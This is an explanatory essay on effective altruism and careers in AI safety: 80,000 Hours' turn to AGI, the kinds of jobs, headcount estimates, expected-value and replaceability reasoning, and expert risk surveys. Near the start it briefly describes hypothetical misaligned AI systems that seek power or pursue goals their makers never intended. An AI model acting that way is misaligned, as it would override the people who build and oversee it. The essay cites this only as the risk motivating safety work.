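# Effective altruism and careers in AI safety: the arguments, the roles and the shortage of people

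## What counts as an AI safety career, and how did effective altruism come to promote it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. It took shape in Britain and the United States between about 2009 and 2012, mostly among people who wanted to know which charities they should give to. AI safety is work to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI, through technical research, policy, or support for either. The two share many people and a good deal of funding, but many effective altruists work on other problems, such as malaria or the welfare of farm animals, and a lot of AI safety researchers have never been involved in EA.

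People disagree about which harms AI safety covers. 80,000 Hours (2026), the career-advice charity that grew out of effective altruism, concentrates on "existential" dangers, meaning those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its examples are misaligned AI systems (ones that seek power or pursue other goals their makers never intended), extreme concentration of power in a few hands, and AI that makes biological catastrophes more likely. Others use the term more broadly. In spring 2026, a contractor spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS, which trains safety researchers. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), the contractor describes being surprised to find the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of "AI psychosis", in the same search as groups trying to prevent human extinction. The search also turned up engineers designing chips that could verify how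 much computing power their owners use, and a four-person initiative offering Buddhist insights to AI developers.

### The jobs

Most of the work falls under technical research, policy, operations, field-building or grantmaking.

Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect when they don't. Much of this work is programming. A research engineer at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, might design tasks for a new model, run them, and use the results to judge how dangerous it is. Fewer people do theory, such as proving theorems about kinds of systems that nobody has built yet.

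Policy work covers the rules that governments and companies set for AI, and the research and lobbying behind those rules. An official at the European AI Office in Brussels, for example, might work out how EU law should apply to the most capable models. Think tanks employ people to write the analysis that such officials read, and AI companies employ their own policy staff.

Operations staff keep an organisation running. The head of operations at a research nonprofit handles contracts, payroll and recruitment, and chooses the systems that let a team grow from ten people to forty. Field-building means increasing the number, skill and coordination of people in the field. A typical field-builder manages a fellowship (a paid, time-limited placement with a mentor), which involves choosing among applicants, pairing them with researchers and helping them find work afterwards. Grantmakers decide which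 projects receive philanthropic money, and only a few dozen people in the world do this for AI safety. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), reads proposals, questions applicants and recommends whom to fund and how much to give.

Job titles don't reliably show who works in AI safety. Most definitions of the field include an accountant at a safety nonprofit but exclude a far more technically skilled engineer who makes a chatbot faster. University researchers often do relevant work, on how neural networks work internally or how attackers can fool them, without calling it safety.

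Advisers in this area often discuss career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make a person's later work more useful. Someone might spend three years as a software engineer at a large technology company, without working on AI safety, to become good enough for a research post. People need very different amounts of career capital. A doctorate in machine learning takes four to six years and is close to the default for people who want to lead research, but Daniel Ziegler dropped out of one at Stanford, prepared for six weeks for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job.

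### From donating to direct work

Organisations devoted to the dangers of AI are older than the name "effective altruism". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit now in Berkeley, dates from 2000 and has worked on AI safety since about 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Both were small, and few other organisations worked on the subject for most of their first decade.

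Effective altruism began with a focus on poverty and charity. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked in finance, could find little good data on which charities achieved anything, so they set up GiveWell to research the question full time. In November 2009 Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. The movement got its name in 2011.

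MacAskill and Benjamin Todd also founded 80,000 Hours that year. On his website, MacAskill describes its purpose as helping young people use the 80,000 hours of a working life to make a difference. If one charity could be many times more effective than another, the same might be true of careers. MacAskill dates the founding to October, but the entry *80,000 Hours* on the movement's online forum gives July, with High Impact Careers as the original name.

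In its early years the organisation strongly emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. For example, a trader who gives away half of a large salary can pay for several charity workers. This advice brought the charity much of its early press coverage. The alternative is direct work, which means working on the problem itself, for example as a researcher, official or manager.

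By 2015 the advice had shifted. In July of that year MacAskill published a survey in which the staff of 80,000 Hours estimated what portion of altruistically motivated graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The median answer was 15%. Only a handful of people were surveyed, and the result met resistance, with one reply suggesting about half and perhaps as many as 80%. But practice had already moved in the staff's direction. Only about 10% of those attending EA Global, the movement's main conference, had earning to give as their long-term plan. A year later Todd (2016), in *What's the highest impact career?*, said his conference talk would explain why the answer was "probably not earning to give". The organisation now emphasised research, advocacy and policy. Even then, it was debatable whether good causes were shorter of people than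 of money. In an informal survey that 80,000 Hours ran at EA Global, organisations in the movement reported being only slightly more constrained by people than by money.

### The turn to AI

The charity has ranked risks from AI first among world problems since 2016. For years afterwards it still covered a wide range of causes, and some of its programmes gave AI more attention than others. Todd has since said that it "wasn't fast enough" to recommend AI more strongly after ChatGPT appeared.

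The larger change came on 20 March 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the staff announced that their proactive effort would go to helping people work on the arrival of AGI, or artificial general intelligence: roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They gave as reasons that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, that the laws and norms around it were still unformed, and that few people were working on the risks. The announcement had practical consequences for anyone who came to them for advice on another cause:

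- Old articles on other problems would stay online, with less promotion.
- New articles on subjects irrelevant to AGI would more or less stop, as would research into careers outside AI.
- The job board would keep listing other kinds of post, but with a higher bar for including them.

80,000 Hours presented this as a bet that might fail and said that not everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. It pointed readers with other priorities to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, two smaller advice organisations.

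80,000 Hours kept its focus on advanced AI in the strategy it published in May 2026. It still calls itself cause-neutral, meaning that it would change its focus if it stopped believing that advanced AI was the most pressing problem. It also still considers itself part of the EA ecosystem, though most of its audience is now outside the movement. It expects AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks by 2040, and possibly much sooner. It says it chose a conservative date so that the document would not become outdated.

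It is also growing. Koehler (2026) reported in May that it had 50 staff and was hiring for eight more posts, at salaries from $90,000 to $253,000. According to the Wikipedia article *80,000 Hours*, its largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, which gave it more than $20 million up to 2025. Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of the field that 80,000 Hours recruits for.

By September 2026, the range of careers had grown well beyond researcher and donor. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists nine AI-focused paths. They are technical research, governance and policy, field-building, grantmaking, AI security (protecting AI systems from theft and attack), AI hardware, safety and governance work related to China, macrostrategy research (working out what the biggest questions are as AI changes the world), and advocacy. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better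 applicant* describes advocacy as anything from building relationships with decision makers to organising grassroots movements. A separate list of other top paths includes operations management, earning to give, journalism, nuclear security and US electoral politics.

### How many people do this work?

Nobody keeps a register of people working in AI safety. The most detailed public figures come from Stephen McAleese, who estimated the size of the field in 2022 and 2025. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one.

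| | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth fitted to the 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | about 300 | about 600 | 21% |
| Non-technical | about 100 | about 500 | about 30% |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | |

He lists every AI safety organisation he can find, estimates how many people at each one work on safety, and adds up the estimates. For 2025 he found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then went through their staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. He calls the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 FTEs between them. The non-technical list has 49 organisations, including think tanks, campaign groups and government bodies, with 500 FTEs. An earlier version counted the research group Apart Research twice, at 10 FTEs and at 40, which was corrected after a reader noticed.

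Safety staff at the big companies are the hardest to count, because a company such as Google DeepMind does not publish a list of them and many employees work on safety only part of the time. McAleese looked at the companies' research agendas and papers and counted teams that seemed to work full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He arrived at 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Readers thought these figures were low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40. McAleese accepted that he could be undercounting.

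Universities pose a similar problem. The list counted 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there estimated 18 technical FTEs. He also pointed out that the list omitted many Chinese groups, and suggested that the total measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, which is fewer than the number who work on AI safety. Publication data support this. An automated classifier found 954 AI safety papers at leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, and only 150 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, though writing a paper on a safety topic does not make someone a full-time safety researcher. The list also overcounts in places. It gave 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a member of staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

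Part of the increase from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 comes from the later list including organisations that the earlier one had missed. Taken at face value, the two totals imply growth of about 40% a year, well above either fitted rate. The non-technical count is less reliable than the technical one. In 2022 one critic went through the non-technical list entry by entry and argued for about 55 people where McAleese had 93, and McAleese revised several entries as a result.

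The fitted rates are also flawed because McAleese estimated earlier years from the 2025 data by assuming that each organisation had always had its present staff. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was. His 2022 model, which assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, gave 28% a year for technical researchers. The 30% for non-technical work can only be a rough average, because it comes from a straight-line fit, which has no constant percentage rate.

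No comparable count for 2026 appears to be public. The mapping that the contractor did for MATS should eventually supply one, but MATS has yet to release the results. The contractor's notes in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describe some of the difficulties. The same names appeared repeatedly in senior positions at several organisations, often because a funder had taken an advisory role at each, so a careless count would include them three or four times. Counts also tend to miss contractors. Some organisations divide their effort among several problems. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, puts an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort into AI.

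If McAleese's fitted rates held for another year, there would be about 1,400 FTEs in 2026. Looser estimates are higher. 80,000 Hours says "only a few thousand people" are working on the problem, and Todd, judging from the organisations he knows, is confident that the number working on misalignment is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He says 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates but not published them. These figures are compatible if the higher ones include part-timers, academics and company staff whom an organisation-by-organisation list misses. The number of people who do a substantial amount of safety work is probably in the low thousands, and McAleese's 1,100 is better read as a rough count of the dedicated core in 2025.

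## How much difference could one more person make?

The usual argument for working in AI safety is that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, that few people work on preventing one, and that their work can make it less likely. If so, one more person does a great deal of good in expectation. "In expectation" means weighting each possible outcome by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand lives counts as one life saved. The argument can be sound even if almost everyone who joins turns out to make no difference.

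### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually compare problems on three factors. Coefficient Giving created the approach, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives each factor a definition that can take a number:

- **Scale:** if people solved the whole problem, how much better would the world be?
- **Neglectedness:** how many people, or how much money, already go towards solving it?
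- **Tractability** (80,000 Hours says "solvability"): if direct effort on the problem doubled, what fraction of what remains would that solve?

The three multiply to give the good done by one extra person, because the middle terms cancel:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person)

Suppose, for illustration, that solving the problem of dangerous AI would lower the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, and that doubling a field of 1,000 people would solve a tenth of the problem. Doubling the field would then lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each of the 1,000 new people would contribute a thousandth of that reduction, which is 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.

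80,000 Hours does the same calculation with scores, where every two points represent a factor of ten. These inputs would score 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability. The total is 28, which corresponds to the same 0.001% in the organisation's conversion table. 80,000 Hours calls such figures "extremely approximate" and prefers to use the scores to rank problems.

A problem can score well on scale and neglectedness but poorly on tractability. Ageing accounts for almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and only a handful of institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about, which may be why so few people try. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, such as placing little value on future generations. The critique *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework still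 gives this factor too much weight.

The answer also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. If their estimate of its scale includes engineered pandemics and AI-assisted coups, their count of the people working on it has to include those trying to prevent them. Counting every AI catastrophe but only alignment researchers will overstate how much difference one more person could make.

### Why each newcomer adds less than the last

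Dividing the value of a doubling equally among the newcomers ignores diminishing returns. The standard way to account for diminishing returns comes from Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), part of a Future of Humanity Institute series on research priorities.

Cotton-Barratt models a field as a set of separate problems, some of which take thousands of times more work than others. He assumes that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly across orders of magnitude, so about as many problems need 10 to 20 units of work as need 100 to 200. He also assumes that harder problems are no more valuable to solve than easy ones. The second group therefore takes about ten times as much work as the first and yields about the same benefit. If people solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort produces roughly the same amount of progress.

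The benefit from N people is k ln N plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm and k measures how well the problem responds to effort. Doubling the number of people adds k ln 2, however large the field is. One more person adds about k/N, so a newcomer's value is roughly inversely proportional to the number of people already there.

Researchers don't take problems in order of difficulty, so Cotton-Barratt tried other orders. Returns are also roughly logarithmic if researchers always choose the problem that offers the most benefit for the effort required. If they work on everything at once, returns fall off a little more slowly. In one toy model with 100 problems, doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

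Some real-world evidence suggests that returns to research are logarithmic. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly level while research spending grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce, although Cotton-Barratt notes that there may be other causes. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found a similar pattern in "first rate" scientific discoveries.

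AI safety may not fit the model well. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields where one discovery matters far more than all the others, and some people think that preventing misaligned AI depends on a single breakthrough. He models that case separately, as one problem of unknown difficulty, and again finds roughly logarithmic returns in expectation. He also warns that the logarithmic law breaks down at the beginning and end of a field. A study he cites by Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. If AI safety still counts as young, the value of adding one more person falls more slowly as the field grows than the logarithmic model predicts.

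### A worked estimate

The following calculation assumes that the field has 1,100 people, that doubling it for as long as the danger lasts would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The first figure is a rough count, and the second is a guess that nobody knows how to check.

If a doubling is worth 0.01, then k = 0.01 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.0144. One more person adds 0.0144 ÷ 1,100, which is about 0.000013, or 1 in 76,000. Multiplied by 8 billion, that comes to some 105,000 expected lives. (Sharing the percentage point equally among 1,100 newcomers would give 1 in 110,000. The first to arrive adds more than that average and the last adds less.)

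If the work is a hundred times less effective than the original guess, doubling the field cuts the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and one more person saves about 1,050 lives in expectation. GiveWell's top charities save a life for very roughly $5,000, so a donor who gives them $50,000 a year for 40 years saves about 400. On these assumptions, the AI safety career saves more lives in expectation than the donor's giving unless the work is more than about 260 times less effective than the original guess.

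The size of the field matters less than this. When the field had 400 people, one more person was worth about 290,000 expected lives at the same value of k. Growth to 1,100 people cut this marginal value to about 36% of what it was (400 ÷ 1,100). If the true headcount is 3,000, the estimate falls to about 38,000 lives. Under square-root returns, the same growth from 400 to 1,100 would have cut the marginal value only to 60%.

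Others have made similar calculations with very different results. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted in April 2026, has a low case and a median case that differ by a factor of more than 20,000. In the low case, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%, and each saves about 40 years of life per year of work. In the median case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of reducing it by 5%, and each saves about a million years of life per year of work.

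*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* uses deliberately sceptical inputs and still estimates that an early-career researcher's work is worth as much as donating a few million dollars a year. Its author later endorsed the post only as a demonstration of what those inputs imply.

Some of these estimates also divide what the whole field achieves by the number of people in it, which gives the average value per person rather than the marginal value of one more. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, an earlier estimate, pointed out that 500 people would probably have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000. If returns are logarithmic, the next person to join an established field always adds less than its average member.

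### How likely is a catastrophe?

Nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened, so most of the evidence comes from asking people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the best-known survey, covered 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Their median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

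More recent figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause, so AI would account for most of the danger.

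A third survey produced more alarming headlines because it set a much lower bar for catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The experts judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A loss of $100 billion or a million deaths was enough to count as catastrophic, and the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) adds the global collapse of democracy and civil rights to the list. Because a very expensive cyberattack would qualify, the estimates are of little use for judging the risk of extinction.

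Sceptics give far lower estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In the spring of 2023, the organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI to work through their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median estimates for an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

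The table shows the worked estimate recalculated with these figures, assuming that doubling the field removes a tenth of the risk and that every catastrophe kills everyone. The second assumption overstates the death toll where respondents also had disempowerment in mind.

| Chance of catastrophe | Who gave it | Chance that one more person prevents it | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worried group, 2023 | 1 in 38,000 | 210,000 |
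| 10% | AI researchers, higher median, 2023 | 1 in 76,000 | 105,000 |
| 5% | AI researchers, lower median, 2023 | 1 in 150,000 | 52,000 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| 0.12% | Sceptics, 2023 | 1 in 6.4 million | 1,300 |

The expected effect is large even at the sceptics' estimate of the risk, as long as one accepts the assumption about the tenth. A low estimate of the risk therefore defeats the argument only if one also has some doubt about tractability.

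One might also object that the numbers mean nothing. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are, and treats them as having a special ability to see the future. The survey by Grace and colleagues supports this. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. If wording can move a date by 69 years, it would be unwise to rely on the difference between 5% and 10%. In defence of the survey, the answers about extinction varied much less with wording, and Grace and colleagues present them as educated guesses from people who are not trained forecasters. Someone choosing a career also has to act on some view of the risk,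 and ignoring the risk amounts to treating it as close to zero.

There is no good way yet to decide which group to believe. A 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts know little about the core ideas of AI safety, which might explain some of the low estimates. But the people who study those ideas most closely were often worried to begin with. Forecasting records might eventually help. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, questions resolving in 2030 should show whether people who are good at medium-term prediction hold different views about long-term risks.

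### Is the field still neglected?

Much of the argument dates from when the field was tiny. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. There are now at least ten times as many, so under the formula each newcomer adds at most a tenth as much as one did then, all else being equal.

The official counts may also have always been too low. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the pseudonymous author technicalities modelled the useful work of academics in neighbouring areas and concluded that it was at least of the same order as the effort of effective altruists. The author had high confidence that the contribution was notable but low confidence in the exact figures. The conference data for 2026 fit this, since most of the safety papers had no link to a known safety organisation. If outsiders contribute as much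 as the dedicated field, total effort is equivalent to 2,200 people and a newcomer is worth half as much, and if they contribute ten times as much, a newcomer is worth one-eleventh as much.

When 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness, it counts only direct effort. It accounts for outsiders' work by lowering the score for solvability, because doubling the dedicated field will achieve less where outsiders have already tried the promising ideas. Counting outsiders' work under neglectedness instead would also work. It would be a mistake to count only the dedicated people and also assume that nobody else has made progress.

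Someone who starts a four-year doctorate today will finish in a larger field. If the field grows by 25% a year, for example, it will have about 2,700 people by then, and a newcomer will add about 41% of what one adds now. Governments may also intervene. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything worse could happen.

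Still, these corrections are small compared with the disagreement over the risk itself. On 80,000 Hours' scoring system, growth from 400 to 1,100 people lowers the score by less than one point out of 16. The framework estimates that global health receives about $300 billion a year, far more than AI safety does even on a generous count. AI researchers seem to agree that the work gets too little attention. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% said society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does, though the question covered research on any risk from AI, not only extinction.

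### Does the work lower the risk?

The premise that one more person would make a difference has the least evidence behind it. A charity that hands out bed nets can compare deaths in villages with and without them. AI safety researchers can't make a similar comparison because there is only one world to observe. If no catastrophe happens, it will be hard to tell whether their work prevented one or whether it was never going to happen.

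The expert surveys help a little. When the 272 experts assumed that governments and companies adopted "pragmatic mitigations", the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 fell from 18 to five. So they think effort can reduce the danger. But the remaining five include dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power, which worry AI safety people most. The experts also assumed that the measures were already in place, so their answers don't measure how much difference one more researcher would make.

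Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the central technical problem in AI safety, using Stuart Russell's description of it. Russell, a computer scientist, worries that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of those surveyed, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

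In its review of technical research as a career, 80,000 Hours called the problem "moderately tractable", while saying it was highly uncertain. Any solution has to keep working as AI systems improve and leave them useful enough to compete with less safe ones, or companies won't adopt it. But 80,000 Hours argued that the field was young and that promising research directions kept appearing. It acknowledged that people in the field strongly disagree about what will work, so some of them are probably spending their careers on approaches that will fail.

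The effect might even be negative. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* argues that the hard part is making sure one's impact is positive at all. In their view, worthless research does harm by taking up other people's attention, and researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage everyone else to relax. Safety work can also help companies build more capable AI sooner.

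The possibility that a newcomer does harm reduces the expected benefit but does not refute the argument. Suppose a newcomer has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 76,000, the figure in the worked estimate, and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The net effect is a tenth as large, or about 10,500 expected lives. At 50–50 the net effect is zero, and if harm is more likely than benefit, the person should stay out of the field. The estimate therefore depends heavily on these odds, which few people entering the field are in a good position to judge. The risk of harm also gives them a reason to care about which job they take and who checks their work, since one project may be clearly useful and another harmful.

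### Should a small chance of a huge benefit guide a life?

If the worked estimate is right, one person's career has about a 1 in 76,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Some people find it absurd to organise 40 years around odds like that. Philosophers call a more general version of this worry fanaticism. If a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however tiny, then anyone who promises a big enough prize can tell us what to do.

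Advocates reply that each person's chance of averting the disaster is small only because many people share the work. Together, the 1,100 extra people in the example have a 1 in 100 chance of averting it, and few would call that negligible. Most people already accept this reasoning in other cases. Hardly anyone thinks it is irrational to vote or to serve in the military, even though a single vote rarely decides an election and a single soldier rarely decides a war.

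The reply is convincing at 1 in 76,000 but less so at 1 in 6.4 million, at the bottom of the table, where the case depends on multiplying a very small guess by a very large one. Errors in such estimates tend to make a cause look better than it is, because people pursue the causes with the highest estimates, and those are the most likely to be overestimates. It is reasonable to discount the speculative 1,300 lives heavily when comparing them with the donor's 400, which are estimated from trials and death counts.

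The stakes are much higher still if we count people not yet born. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's most important decisions, partly because so many people could live then. Extinction would prevent all of those lives. Accepting this view makes the case for AI safety work far stronger, but also more open to the charge of fanaticism. The paper discusses "cluelessness", the worry that nobody can know the long-run consequences of an act well enough to be guided by them. The worked estimate counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on longtermism.

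### Do other problems have a better claim?

Critics who focus on present-day harms say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their argument that speculative scenarios distract from research and regulation on discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Many AI researchers have similar priorities. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 of them in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

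The question asked for a single greatest worry, so the other 97% may still think extinction is possible. Someone can give it a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. Only about 5% of invited researchers completed the survey, so respondents may not be typical. The two agendas also overlap. A further 4% named alignment and control, another 4% named the concentration of power, and some malicious uses, such as attacks on infrastructure, could be catastrophic.

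But people working on present harms can see who is being hurt, try a remedy and find out fairly soon whether it helped. The expected-value calculation tends to obscure this advantage. Someone who doubts that research on future AI systems will reduce the risk, or who gives little weight to estimates that can't be checked, has a good reason to work on present harms instead.

The same goes for problems unrelated to AI. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems. Its framework puts spending on ending factory farming at under $100 million a year, less than a thousandth of what is spent on global health. Someone who cares a lot about animals could therefore use the same three factors and choose a different career.

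Individual ability can also change the ranking. According to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. That difference is as large as many of the gaps between problems, so a gifted malaria researcher who would be an average AI safety researcher might well do more good by staying with malaria.

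## Would someone else do the job anyway?

Estimates of what one more person adds to AI safety assume that the field grows by one person. But most people enter it by taking a job, and if they had turned the job down, the employer would probably have hired someone else. The relevant measure is their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would have happened otherwise. They are replaceable to the extent that someone else would have done the job about as well.

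### The gap between first and second

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. Sophie would therefore save one extra life a week by taking the job. If she instead took a lucrative job and gave away two-thirds of her salary, nearly all of her donations would be extra, because the person who would otherwise have had that job would probably have given very little.

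In its early years, 80,000 Hours used this argument to support earning to give. But even in MacAskill's paper, replaceability plays a small part. He guesses that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. He assumes her donations could pay two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, which gives a factor of 20. Replaceability gives the remaining factor of two, because he assumes that half of what she would have achieved at the charity would have happened anyway.

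The simple view also ignores what happens to the runner-up if they don't get the job. They do something else, perhaps pushing a third person out of another post. Todd called this the "iteration effect" in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). MacAskill concedes in a footnote to his paper that the real situation can be much more complicated than Sophie's. He later called the version that stops at the runner-up "simplistic replaceability", a term 80,000 Hours repeats in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014).

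A year later Todd apologised for sometimes presenting the simple view. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he pointed out that an employer may hire nobody if the best candidate says no, that the best candidate may be far better than the next, and that the displaced candidate can do other good work. He worried that the simple view had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

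People had also used replaceability to excuse harm. In his paper, MacAskill defends working for a petrochemical company in order to donate, partly on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do the job and cause about as much pollution. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and spent the profits on saving 1,200 Jews. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog quotes a Wall Street veteran who thinks the mortgage securitisation industry did more harm than its workers could undo by giving away everything they ever earned. Todd objects in his revision that even if half the harm would have happened anyway, the person who takes the job is still responsible for the other half, which may be a lot.

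### Following the chain

Suppose a safety organisation offers someone a research post in which she would produce 100 units of useful work. The runner-up would produce 80 in the same post. If she accepts, the runner-up takes a second post and produces 50 there, where a third person would have produced 40. In her own best alternative, she would produce 15.

| | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
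| First post | 100 (applicant) | 80 (runner-up) |
| Second post | 50 (runner-up) | 40 (third person) |
| Her alternative | 0 | 15 (applicant) |
| Total | 150 | 135 |

Accepting the job adds 20 in the first post and 10 in the second, but she gives up 15, so the net gain is 15. She would have estimated the gain at 85 if she had counted only her own output, and at 5 if she had compared herself only with the runner-up and ignored the second post.

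The result depends heavily on details that sound minor. If the employer would have left the post empty, the gain is the full 85. If the runner-up can't find any other useful work, the gain is 5. If the runner-up is just as good as she is, the gain is minus 5, so she should take her alternative. The example also assumes that the third person would otherwise have nothing useful to do, but in reality the chain would probably continue.

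She can estimate the 15 fairly well, since she knows her other options. She can make a rough guess at her own 100, but the employer can better judge how far ahead of the runner-up she is. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* suggests asking hiring managers how large a donation they would accept in place of her work, how the other candidates compare, and what those candidates would do if rejected. An employer trying to recruit her may not answer neutrally. Probably nobody knows the 50 or the 40, because the runner-up may not have found the second post yet.

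Todd went through the problem again in a podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). He divides a person's true impact by the impact they appear to have, which in the example gives 30% before subtracting the alternative. He lists four things that affect this figure:

- **Diminishing returns:** the UK already has about 100,000 doctors, so one more does less good than the average doctor.
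- **Supply and demand:** an extra applicant pushes wages down slightly, so employers hire slightly more people. Todd guesses that on average this effect leaves about half of the apparent impact.
- **Differences that pay doesn't reflect:** one surgeon may be much better than another on the same salary.
- **Spillovers:** the displaced person does something else.

The second factor varies most between jobs. According to Todd, the number of barristers in the UK is fixed, so a new one takes another's place. A fast-growing organisation that hires everyone above a certain standard and still has vacancies is at the other extreme. Until it reaches its full size, which may take years, each good hire gives it someone it would otherwise lack.

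Some employers in effective altruism have been more like the second case. Todd's example is Coefficient Giving, which gave 12 candidates trial periods and hired only five, though it could easily have afforded more. In animal advocacy, a recruiter commenting on Ball's *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (2025) reported that employers had to readvertise 18% of about 380 high-impact jobs between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of other jobs. Readvertising doesn't prove that nobody suitable applied, since the first hire may have left or the employer may have been too fussy.

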